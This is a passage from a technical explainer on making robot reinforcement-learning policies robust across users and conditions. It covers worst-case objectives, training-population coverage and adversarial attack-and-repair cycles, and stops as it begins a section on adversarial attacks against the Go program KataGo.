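The averaged objective cannot by itself explain the Half-Cheetah result. Policy B in the made-up example has the higher average, but the randomized Half-Cheetah policy had a lower average than the plain policy over its own training range. The plain policy would therefore have solved the randomized training problem better than the policy the algorithm found. Perhaps the slippery trials pushed the robot early on into a gait that suits low friction, and small adjustments could not get it out. A developer can address such an optimization failure with better training, but has to change the objective if the average itself favors the wrong policy.

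More recent experiments also suggest that a wide range makes learning harder. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, without randomization and with four increasingly wide ranges of randomization. One set of test conditions lay inside the two widest ranges but outside the narrowest, yet the wide ranges did not consistently give better results. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, the narrowest range worked well although it contained none of those test conditions. The researchers attribute this to wide ranges making the problem harder and leaving less practice for each part of it. They tested only the best of several training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

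Each task seems to have a best width of training range. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid missed its commanded forward speed by 0.35 metres per second after training with a narrow range, 0.20 with a medium range and 0.27 with a wide one. Varied human partners may pose the same difficulty, since the scratching robot trained with three partners succeeded in only 83% of trials.

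### Training on the worst fraction of cases

One remedy for the averaged objective is to train for the average over only the worst cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the expected reward in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\,[\,J(\pi, m) \mid J(\pi, m) \le q_{\varepsilon}\,]$$

The threshold $q_{\varepsilon}$ is the score that separates the worst fraction from the rest. CVaR is the ordinary average when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and approaches the minimax objective as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, policy B scores 0.30, its success rate with people who have a tremor. Policy A scores 0.90 because it does equally well with everyone.

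This result depends on ranking people by their expected success. If the developer instead runs one trial per person and ranks the trials, the preference reverses. A fails in 10% of trials, so its worst tenth is all failures and scores zero. B fails in 7.9% of trials, so its worst tenth includes some successes and scores 0.21.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 0.900 | 0.921 | B |
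| Worst 10% of people | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| Worst 10% of single trials | 0 | 0.21 | B |
| Minimax over the two groups | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |

Ranking single trials mixes up bad luck with bad treatment of a group. The developer could avoid this by running several trials with each person and ranking the averages, but this takes more simulation.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), the best-known use of CVaR in robot training, has this gap between the objective and the procedure. It defines its objective over simulators with different physical settings, but its algorithm ranks single runs. In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy with only the worst 24 runs (10%). The ranking carries more information than in the example above because the reward is graded instead of pass or fail.

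Using only the worst runs from the start made learning unstable, probably because the policy had too few good runs to learn from. The researchers therefore trained for the average during the first 100 rounds and for the worst tenth during the next 100. They tested the results on a simulated one-legged hopper with varied mass, friction, joint damping and inertia:

| Training objective | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | Reported mean |
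|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,224 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,063 |

A score above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper kept moving without falling until the end of the trial. By that standard, the policy trained for the average fell in more than a quarter of trials, while the policy trained on the worst tenth fell in 5% to 10% of them, although its median score was 5% lower.

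The reported means also differ by 5%, but one of them, 3,224, does not fit the percentiles reported with it, which imply a mean of at most about 3,100 unless the best tenth of trials scored far above the rest. The true drop in the average may therefore have been close to zero.

Training on the worst cases reduced the falls but did not eliminate them. When Rajeswaran and colleagues narrowed the objective to the worst 5% of runs, the 5th percentile rose only from 1,618 to 1,662, while the median dropped to 2,939. Some of the remaining falls may have been unavoidable, but nobody trained a separate policy for those settings to find out.

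The choice of $\varepsilon$ also determines how rare a group must be for its failures to have little effect on the objective. If only 1% of the simulated people had a tremor, they would make up a tenth of B's worst tenth, and B would score 0.921 on that measure, again beating A.

### Reweighting groups and simulators

A developer who knows which groups are at risk can give them more weight in training. In the example, A becomes the better policy once people with a tremor make up more than 13% of the training population. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) automates this for classifiers by shifting weight during training towards the group with the highest loss. One of its tasks was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst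 group.

Reweighting alone left accuracy on the worst group at 41.1%. The network had memorized almost every training photograph, so no group had a higher loss to reduce, and the errors appeared only on new photographs. When the researchers also stopped training early, which prevented memorization, accuracy on the worst group rose to 88.3% and average accuracy fell to 91.8%. Similarly, a robot trained with a few fixed partners might learn to work so well with all of them that a worst-case objective could not improve training further, and still fail with a new partner of the same type.

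For physical conditions, a developer can reweight the simulators themselves. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give simulator $k$ the weight

$$w_k \propto \rho_k \, e^{-\beta V_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is its original weight and $V_k$ is an estimate of how well the current policy does in it. With $\beta$ at zero, the weights stay as they were and training is for the average. As $\beta$ grows, the weight concentrates on the worst simulator, as in minimax. The method limits how far the weights may move from the original ones and sets $\beta$ accordingly. A second component of the method also tilts training towards bad outcomes within each run.

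### What caution costs in ordinary use

Critics of worst-case training object that it produces overly cautious policies that perform worse in ordinary use. This objection applies most to full minimax, which scores only the worst case, but CVaR can have the same problem. If a tenth of the population hides the itchy arm, training on the worst tenth may consist almost entirely of trials in which no policy can scratch the itch.

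Training a robot to avoid the worst outcomes can make it slower but less likely to fall. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained policies to maximize average reward while keeping the CVaR above a floor. On a real four-legged robot, they compared the most cautious policy, which guarded against the worst 5% of outcomes, with an ordinarily trained one. On flat ground, the robot finished a course in 18 seconds with the cautious policy and 12 with the ordinary one. On artificial grass with hidden soccer cones, it stayed on its feet in 85% of trials with the cautious policy and 55% with the ordinary one.

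On a ramp, however, the most cautious policy did worse than a moderately cautious one. It succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 70% for the moderately cautious policy and 30% for the ordinary one. It failed to climb the ramp in about 30% of its attempts, and at full speed it sometimes did not advance at all when commanded to walk forward. Each policy had 15 trials per surface, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

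Tasks that require contact may be especially vulnerable to excessive caution. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to push a T-shaped block into position. Before each action, the robot compared possible movements across several randomized physics models. When it ranked movements by their worst outcome, it often stalled and generally performed worst. Ranking them by their best outcome usually worked best.

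The researchers suggest that a push which works in only some models looks bad in the worst case, even if it would bring the robot closer to success. The experiment covered one task with 20 trials per setting, and the robot planned its movements instead of using a trained policy. But scratching also requires contact, and a scratching robot that judged each approach by its worst outcome might learn to keep away from the arm, which would prevent injuries but not relieve the itch.

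Defenders of worst-case training reply that the cost can be small if the method is less extreme. Kim and Sreenath tested this with a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable. The unfamiliar conditions had a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances than those in training:

| Training method | Error, familiar conditions | Error, unfamiliar conditions | Crashes, unfamiliar conditions |
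|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

As expected, EPOpt has a larger error than plain training in familiar conditions and a smaller one in unfamiliar conditions. The new method avoids nearly all of the increase in familiar conditions. But the errors cover only flights that did not crash, and the crash rates come from 20 flights. A drone that crashes in 14% of flights would still complete 20 flights in a row without crashing about 5% of the time.

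Randomization can also improve robustness with almost no loss of ordinary performance. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy trained on a simulated pendulum with a fixed mass needed a safety override about 30% of the time when the mass dropped by 30%. After training with varied masses, it needed no override, and its ordinary performance barely changed. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the task and the range of randomization.

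Another approach is to include ordinary performance in the training objective. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) estimate each action's reward under normal conditions and under the worst permitted disturbance of the robot's observations. They then train the policy to choose actions that do well in both cases.

Zeng and Dixit instead let the robot choose its level of caution during use. It tries several policies and increasingly uses the one that earns the most reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the highest-earning policy within about two minutes. On the grass, it abandoned the most cautious policy because that policy earned less reward, even though it had stayed upright most often. An assistive robot that chose this way would also have to try its riskier policies on the user.

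*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends that developers measure the robot's physical properties as accurately as is practical, randomize only the remaining uncertainty, and test in both normal conditions and settings held back from training. This advice works better for friction and mass than for human movement, because a developer cannot measure in advance how a future user will move.

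### The worst case within a specified set

All of these remedies look for the worst case within a set that someone has specified. Sagawa and colleagues need to know the groups before training, and Liang and colleagues consider only disturbances below a fixed size. Adversaries search more freely, but only within the actions they can take and the strategies they happen to learn. Policies that Vinitsky and colleagues trained against one adversary did badly against adversaries from other training runs.

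Robustness can extend somewhat beyond the training conditions. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper with varied friction, damping and inertia but a fixed torso mass. It still coped with a broad range of masses, but was less robust than a hopper trained with varied mass. The developer could learn this only by testing with different masses.

If some real users flinch when the tool touches them but none of the simulated people do, flinching doesn't affect the average, worst-tenth or minimax score. A policy that stops when a person flinches can then get the same three scores as a policy that strikes the person.

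## Why a finite training population leaves behaviour uncovered

A developer who learns that users flinch can add members who flinch to the training population. But people differ in many other ways, and a finite population can't include every variation. Whether the gaps matter depends on how many kinds of behaviour require a different response from the robot, and on how well the trained policy handles people whose behaviour falls between that of the members it trained with.

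### Measuring coverage

Suppose the training population has members $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and $Q$ gives the probability of meeting each person $h$ in use. Let $d(h, m_i)$ measure how much person $h$ differs from member $m_i$. Coverage at distance $r$ is then a probability:

$$C_r = \Pr_{h \sim Q}\left[\, \min_i \, d(h, m_i) \le r \,\right]$$

$C_r$ is the share of encounters in which the person lies within distance $r$ of at least one training member. If $C_r$ is 80%, then in one encounter out of five the robot meets someone farther than $r$ from every training member.

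The result depends heavily on the choice of $d$. A useful distance is small when the same robot behaviour works for both people. Two people whose itches are a centimetre apart are then close, while two people with the same itch are far apart if one offers the arm and the other pulls it away. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the cooking game Overcooked. Two chefs may walk different routes while both only carry onions, so a distance that compares routes would count them as different even though they need the same help.

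Developers can rarely calculate $C_r$, because nobody knows $Q$ for future users. The right value of $r$ depends on how far the policy generalizes, which they can learn only by testing. Even full coverage would not guarantee success, since a policy can fail with people who were in its training population.

### Counting combinations

Suppose people differ in ten features that matter to a scratching robot, such as itch location, strength, tremor and reaction speed, and each feature has five levels. There are then $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 possible combinations. A training population of 80 partners, which is large for this research, covers at most 80 of these combinations, or about 0.0008%. One more feature would multiply the number of combinations by five.

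Varying the surroundings multiplies the number of combinations further. Ten arrangements of furniture would turn 9.8 million combinations into 98 million. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, point out that popular population methods vary the partners but keep the environment fixed, whereas a system in real use may meet new people in new places.

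The count exaggerates the problem if a failure depends on only a few of the features. If the robot fails with anyone who has a severe tremor and slow reactions, whatever their other eight features, a single partner with both is enough to expose the failure. For partners drawn at random, with all levels equally likely, the expected share of the combinations of $k$ features that $n$ partners contain is

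$$1 - \left(1 - 5^{-k}\right)^n$$

With 80 partners, this gives:

| Features the failure depends on | Combinations of those features | Share that 80 random partners contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 96% |
| 3 | 125 | 47% |
| 4 | 625 | 12% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0008% |

Eighty partners are enough to cover failures that depend on one or two features, but they miss about half of the combinations of three. A failure that occurs only with a jerk of a certain size, in a certain arm posture, while the tool is touching the skin already depends on three features.

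### Why a small population may still be enough

People who favour population training can reply that the count overstates how varied behaviour is. Height and reaction speed may change how someone carries out a strategy without changing the strategy. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspect that the number of opponents a policy needs depends more on the number of high-level strategies than on the size of the environment. They note that some simple games have many strategies, while some visually complex video games have only a handful of sensible ones.

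Policies also generalize between members of the training population. A network trained with itches near the wrist and near the elbow can often handle one halfway between them, because similar inputs tend to produce similar movements. The population therefore needs members spread across the range, but not one for every point in it. Generalization works less well where the correct response changes abruptly, for instance when only a slight difference in how the person moves indicates that the itch is on the upper arm rather than the forearm.

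*PopGen* supports this reply. Teiletche and colleagues had language models describe different ways of playing Overcooked and write a program for each. They trained agents with between one and eight distinct partners, then tested them with four hand-written partners not used in training. With one or two training partners, every agent earned almost no reward with at least one test partner. From three training partners on, the reward with the worst test partner rose, reaching an average of up to 39. The average reward across all test partners levelled off after four training partners.

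But the agents still had large gaps after the gains levelled off. In the main comparison, agents trained with four generated partners earned an average of 212 with those partners and 121 with the test partners, a drop of 43%. They earned 341 with a test partner who loads onions and starts the pot, but only 36 with one who loads onions and leaves the agent to start the pot. Starting the pot is a small extra job, so a better policy could probably have avoided much of this loss.

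### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether robots generalize beyond the adversaries they trained with. They repeated the training with different random seeds, which set a network's starting parameters and the random choices during training. Then they paired each robot with the adversaries from the other runs. All the adversaries could disturb the robot in the same way and with the same maximum strength, so only their learned strategies were new to the robot.

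Robots trained with one adversary did well against it and extremely badly against the adversaries from every other run. Robots trained with three adversaries generally held up against adversaries from any run. A developer who looked only at the final training reward would have missed the weakness of the one-adversary robots.

The test may flatter the robots trained with three adversaries. Each of their scores is an average over three adversaries, which could hide a bad result against one. Their adversaries may also have been weaker, because the total amount of training was the same in every run and three adversaries had to share it. Vinitsky and colleagues reply that robots trained with several adversaries also did better in new physical conditions. They tested this by giving different parts of each robot's body unusually high or low friction, in eight combinations that played no part in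 training:

| Simulated robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training with three adversaries instead of one raised the reward by 75% for Hopper, 7% for Half-Cheetah and 2% for Ant. Hopper's robustness rose with up to three adversaries, then roughly declined as the number increased to eleven. Half-Cheetah was still improving at five, so three is not the best number for every task.

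Total training was fixed, so each additional adversary left less practice for the others. The researchers suspect that the decline occurred because the robot learned to exploit poorly trained adversaries, though they did not confirm this. The decline does not show that three adversaries had found every way to upset the hopper.

### Training against up to 80 opponents

Czempin and Gleave avoided this problem by training every opponent for as long as the main agent. To test the main agent, they froze it and trained new attackers to beat it. The more training an attacker needed, the more robust they considered the agent.

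In the game Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat agents trained by self-play (against copies of themselves), and almost twice as many to beat agents trained with 80 opponents. Populations of 20, 40 and 60 generally fell in between, with diminishing gains as the population grew. However, training an agent together with 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps as self-play.

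Attackers given up to 50 million training steps, twice as many as the agents had trained for, still beat the population-trained agents on average. Surprisingly, self-play agents held up better against attackers trained this long, because the attackers facing them got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacker training is less stable against self-play agents, which also varied widely in how hard they were to beat.

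The results were different in Simple Push, where a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor has to infer it from the defender's movements, much as the scratching robot infers where the person itches. Training the aggressor with two opponents made it clearly more robust than self-play did, but using 4, 8 or 16 opponents brought no visible further benefit. Attackers gained an advantage only if they trained for at least as long as the aggressor, and the advantage was small even when they trained for twice as long.

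Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference to Simple Push having only a handful of high-level strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. This fits the reply to the counting argument, but it is a conjecture based on two games. Simple Push also has a simpler explanation. Attackers could not beat self-play agents there until the researchers added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless symbols, and two opponents may have been just enough to teach the aggressor to ignore them.

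A successful attacker proves that training left some behaviour uncovered, but not that any user would behave that way. The attacker spends 50 million steps learning to defeat the robot, which no user who wants an itch scratched would do. For assistive robots, the more relevant finding is that robustness in Laser Tag grew slowly as the researchers added opponents of the same kind.

### Why members that differ only in seed can share blind spots

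In both studies, the members of a population had the same network design and reward, and differed only in their random seeds. Such a population is diverse only if training happens to lead its members to different strategies.

Teiletche and colleagues measured how often a finite training population leaves behaviour uncovered in a game where two agents score by meeting at any one of four landmarks. They trained four agents with different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. They counted a landmark as covered if it was at least one agent's most frequent choice. On average, the four agents covered 2.8 landmarks, and in one repetition all four had settled on the western one.

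Chance alone would produce a similar result. If each agent picked one of the four landmarks at random, four agents would cover $4 \times (1 - 0.75^4) \approx 2.7$ of them on average. This gap shrinks quickly as the population grows, and 20 random picks would miss at least one of them only about 1% of the time. *ConventionPlay* (2026) reports that random starting points gave enough diversity for its tasks, though they don't guarantee it. This may be because its populations had 30 or 40 members, while it assumed five to eight conventions (settled ways of coordinating) per task.

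A larger population helps much less if training leads every seed to the same strategy. In Overcooked, self-play agents mostly learned to put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or collected soup. Agents that trained with these partners almost never had to load onions themselves, so they earned nothing with a test partner who only fetched dishes and served. Tripling the population to 12 by adding early and middle versions of the same agents did not help, because the added members followed the same strategy with less skill.

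*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes how such a bias can arise. In one of its games, two agents acting at random reach one convention with probability $1/4$ and another with probability $2^{-2k}$, where $k$ sets the size of the game. At $k = 5$, the second probability is less than one in a thousand. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward early, so standard training typically ends with the convention that is easier to find. Raising a bonus for diverse behavior uncovered the rarer convention only occasionally and made training less stable.

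Simulated people could be biased in the same way. If holding the arm still is the easiest way for a simulated person to earn the reward they share with the robot, training with a hundred different seeds may produce only people who hold still.

Robots that differ only in random seed can share a weakness too. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) trained five simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart while a person moved around on the other side of a road. The person could not touch the robot or get in its way, so the best policy would have ignored them. During training, the person took each step in a random direction. When the researchers replaced this person with adversaries, some made the robot freeze mid-task just by loitering near the edge of the map.

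Several of these adversaries also worked on robots they had not trained against. One cut another robot's score by 6.05 points. The drop can exceed the maximum score of 6 because a frozen robot keeps losing points for time. The robots had different seeds, but all had trained with a person who covered only part of the available space.

Lim and Soh then trained robots with a person who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so visited much more of the space. These robots scored at least 5.27 against each of the 15 adversaries. It is unclear whether they also trained new adversaries against these robots, which would be a harder test.

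The improved population still had only one member, so the gain came from the range of situations this person created. A developer should therefore count the situations a population produces as well as its members. But a person's position on a map has only two coordinates, and Lim and Soh doubt that anyone could cover more complex settings as thoroughly.

### Testing a robot on an unfamiliar part of the arm

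A robot might need fewer training partners if it could work out what kind of person it is helping and adapt. The 2022 study by He and colleagues tried this with PALM. An encoder, which is a network with memory, reads the last four time steps of the interaction and condenses them into a code $z$ of four numbers. The robot's policy receives this code along with its current observation. A decoder also uses the code to predict the person's next movement, and training reduces the loss

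$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert D(z) - a^H \rVert^2 + c \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(E(\tau) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}\right)$$

Here $a^H$ is the movement the person makes, $D(z)$ is the decoder's prediction, and $E(\tau)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for the recent interaction $\tau$. The second term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve $\mathcal{N}$, which encourages similar people to have similar codes. The policy learns from reward and by imitating expert robots that had trained together with the simulated people.

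A robot in use can observe how the person moves, but it has no reward signal to show whether it has found the itch. PALM predicts movement, so it can keep learning with a new user. It collects 25 trials, which the researchers estimate takes about two and a half minutes, and then makes one to five small adjustments to predict that user better.

With one of the four arm regions held out for testing, He and colleagues trained the robot on three increasingly varied populations. The table gives rewards relative to those of an ideal robot, and the last column shows a network with memory that has no separate code for the person:

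| Population | PALM, training regions | PALM, held-out region | PALM, held-out region after adaptation | Plain network with memory, held-out region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere in the regions | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, three levels of activity | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

PALM did better than the plain network on the held-out region with every training population. It still lost 36% of its reward there with the simplest population, and adaptation recovered only 0.03 of the missing 0.27. The gains from adaptation with the two simpler populations were no larger than the variation between the three training runs.

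Training the encoder and the policy together made a much larger difference. When the researchers trained the encoder first and then froze it, the rewards on the held-out region fell to 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11. Removing the prediction task mattered less. Without it, the robot scored 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25, so with the simplest population it did about as well as PALM.

More varied populations narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar people, mainly because the robot did worse with the familiar ones. Between the first two rows, the reward on the training regions fell from 0.75 to 0.58, while the reward on the held-out region barely changed. The test people also became more varied from row to row, so the table does not show how a broader training population would affect a fixed group of users.

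He and colleagues say that PALM works best with people close to its training population and would probably fail with an adversarial person, which fits its poor score on the natural-adversarial frontier. Its advantage over other methods was smaller when they tested it on wiping a patch of skin on the forearm of someone in bed, with a quarter of the forearm held out. The researchers think a robot can do this task just by keeping contact with the forearm if the person turns the arm to help. A narrow training population may be enough when one response suits almost everyone.

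### Populations with more varied bodies and abilities

Developers can also build known human differences into a population instead of relying on random seeds. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) did this in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, using a game where one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. Their 45 simulated partners react after roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds, and each notices only changes above its own threshold. Preliminary results suggest that these partners play more like people than unrestricted ones do, but the researchers had not yet tested the trained agents with human players.

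Variety also helps when the training data are recordings of real people. In experiments with *EgoVerse* (2026), a dataset of first-person recordings for training robots, increasing the number of demonstrators from 4 to 12 with the total amount of data held fixed improved generalization to new demonstrators.

Ban and colleagues tested the effect of varied strength in their task of helping people stand up. They modelled weakness by reducing the force that a simulated person's joints can exert. One robot trained with people at full strength, another with people at a quarter of full strength, and a third with both. All three had the same number of demonstrations and faced the same test, which included two intermediate strengths that were absent from training:

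| Strength of people in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full only | 90.3% |
| One quarter only | 94.0% |
| Both | 95.7% |

Each rate comes from 300 simulated attempts, so the robot trained with both groups had only about five more successes than the one trained only with weak people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its lead of about 16 successes over the robot trained only with strong people is more convincing. Most of the benefit seems to have come from including weak people, who need more help, rather than from the mixture itself. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from choosing demanding partners than from adding many partners.

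Variety also has to be realistic to improve coverage. When Ban and colleagues trained simulated people only to vary their movements, joint angles varied by about 8 degrees between trials, but a discriminator could almost always distinguish the motion from real recordings. Training for realism alone reduced the variation to about 2 degrees. Training for both gave 5 degrees of variation and the best realism score. A developer who selected for variation alone would have chosen the least realistic population.

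Generating whole scenes automatically is another way to broaden a population. In *GenPHRI*, language-model agents turn a short request into a simulated scene by choosing the person's posture, placing the person and robot, and writing the robot's motion. They produced 50 caregiving scenarios without manual work, including itch relief, sponge bathing and massage. Critic agents check each stage, and a coordinating agent can send the process back to an earlier one. The researchers tested the value of these checks by removing them from a bathing task and trying the resulting scene with 100 simulated bodies:

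| Version of the system | Bodies for which the robot could reach every planned point |
|---|---|
| Full system | 100% |
| No coordinating agent | 57% |
| Also no critic for placing the person | 37% |
| Also no critic for placing the robot | 1% |
| Also no critic for the person's posture | 0% |
| Also no critic for the robot's motion | 0% |
| No checks at all | 0% |

Each row that begins with "also" removes the coordinating agent and one critic. Each version produced only one scene, so the percentages might differ on another attempt. But the result shows that the number of bodies is a poor measure of coverage, because without the checks the robot would have learned little about the complete task from many or all of the 100 bodies.

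*GenPHRI* trained a scratching robot with 1,000 demonstrations on 100 bodies that varied in shape and posture but did not move. In trials with 12 people, the robot touched 79% of the markers along the forearm. This fell to 63% when participants moved their arm once during the scratching. Training on varied bodies had not fully prepared the robot for movement.

A simulated test would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers moved the arms of simulated people by 2 to 3 centimetres, the robot reached 92% of the markers, the same as without the movement. The real participants, however, chose how far to move. The researchers suggest adding moving people to the training population, but this will help only if the simulated movements resemble those of real users.

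## Why repairing known failures can leave similar ones

When a robot fails with a person its training population did not cover, the obvious repair is to train it with that person. Suppose the scratching robot can then handle the arm movement that previously made it fail. It may have learned to handle moving arms in general, or only that one movement. Repeating the original test cannot show which, because the robot would pass either way.

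### Attack, repair and re-attack

A developer can check whether similar failures remain by re-attacking the robot, which means training a new adversary against the repaired policy. The developer first trains an adversary $a_1$ to make the original policy $\pi_0$ fail, then trains the policy further with $a_1$ present in some or all trials, producing $\pi_1$. Finally, the developer holds $\pi_1$ fixed and trains a new adversary $a_2$ against it.

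Write $f(\pi, a)$ for the share of trials in which policy $\pi$ fails against adversary $a$. The share of the repair that survives the re-attack is then

$$G = \frac{f(\pi_0, a_1) - f(\pi_1, a_2)}{f(\pi_0, a_1) - f(\pi_1, a_1)}$$

$G$ is 1 if the new adversary does no more damage to the repaired policy than the old one does, and 0 if it does as much damage as the old one did before the repair. With made-up numbers, if a robot failed in 80% of trials before the repair, and now fails in 10% against the same adversary and 45% against a new one, then $G$ is (80 − 45)/(80 − 10), or 0.5.

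This number depends on the second adversary. A badly trained $a_2$ makes the repair look more general than it is, while an $a_2$ with more freedom than $a_1$ had makes the comparison harsher. To score their fine-tuned scratching robot, He and colleagues did attack it again, but with the same search that had supplied the failures.

Casual testing is much worse than a trained adversary at finding a robot policy's failures. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues pushed a simulated four-legged robot with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. Four standard tests with random or fixed push patterns caused no falls in 1,000 trials, whereas a learned adversary made the robot fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded. A developer who pushes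 a repaired robot for an afternoon and sees no falls has therefore learned little about whether the repair also prevents similar failures.

### Pushes from the other side

Shi and colleagues demonstrated the whole cycle on this robot, which had to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The first adversary could push it forward, backward and to only one side, and learned to make it fall. The researchers fine-tuned the robot against these pushes and then trained a second adversary that could push to both sides. The robot fell again, mainly because of pushes in the direction that the first adversary could not use.

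The repair did not extend to the mirror image of the failure. It may still have held for the original directions, because the second adversary had an option the first lacked. To test that, the researchers would have needed to restrict the second adversary in the same way as the first.

Another experiment instead restricted the random pushes in the robot's original training to those from within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind, which left the robot weak against pushes from either side. The first adversary learned to push it leftward. After fine-tuning, a second adversary found the remaining weakness to rightward pushes. After another round of fine-tuning, the robot resisted pushes to both sides better.

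Two rounds were enough here because there were only two sides. The researchers note that their search usually converges on one strategy per run, even when a controller has several weaknesses. The first attack therefore revealed the weakness on only one side, and a developer who stopped after repairing it would have had no sign of the weakness on the other.

If a repair uses only trials with leftward pushes, it can improve the robot's response to rightward pushes only as a side effect. People see the two pushes as the same problem because they know the robot's body is symmetrical, but the network receives separate numbers for the left and right legs, and ordinary training does not build in that symmetry.

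Developers can supply that knowledge. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, penalize a humanoid during training if its response to a mirrored situation is not the mirror image of its original response. They intended this to make the robot walk more naturally, but it should also help a repair made for one side of the body work on the other. The method works only for similarities that a developer can specify in advance, and there is no formula for converting a jerk of the elbow into an equally disruptive movement of the shoulder.

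### An opponent that lies on the ground

The best-known early evidence on re-attack comes from games between simulated humanoid robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies that had trained for at least 680 million steps against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An adversarial blocker trained for only 20 million steps won 87% of games, compared with 48% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

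The runner fell because of how it reacted to the blocker's observed position. When the researchers hid that position, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary. Strange behavior alone was not enough to cause falls, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. The adversary had found particular body positions that disrupted the runner's network.

Gleave and colleagues then fine-tuned the runner against this adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the original had before the repair. By the measure above, $G$ is zero or slightly negative, so the repair did not reduce how often newly trained adversaries won.

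The new adversaries, however, won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original had won without contact. The researchers concluded that the repair did seem to protect against attacks that confuse the runner, and they thought larger versions of it were promising. $G$ cannot show this because it counts falls from tripping and falls from confusion in the same way. A developer who re-attacks a repaired robot should therefore watch the new failures before deciding that the repair achieved nothing.

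The repair also caused regressions against the normal blocker, the opponent that the runner was most likely to meet. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Even when the researchers mixed normal games into the training, the normal blocker won 57% of the time, up from 48%.

Later adversaries can disrupt a policy without taking part in its task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to influence the victim policy through their shared surroundings. In a driving simulator, the bystanders cut the success of well-trained policies by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. Existing defences failed to stop the attacks in the experiments. A repair based on direct opponents would have contained no examples of such interference.

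### Nine rounds of repair in Go

One round of repair may be too few, and the simulated humanoids may not have been very capable to begin with. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested both points with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Go players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Earlier researchers had found that KataGo misjudges the safety of groups that form a ring. An adversary that exploited this won 97% of games against KataGo, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

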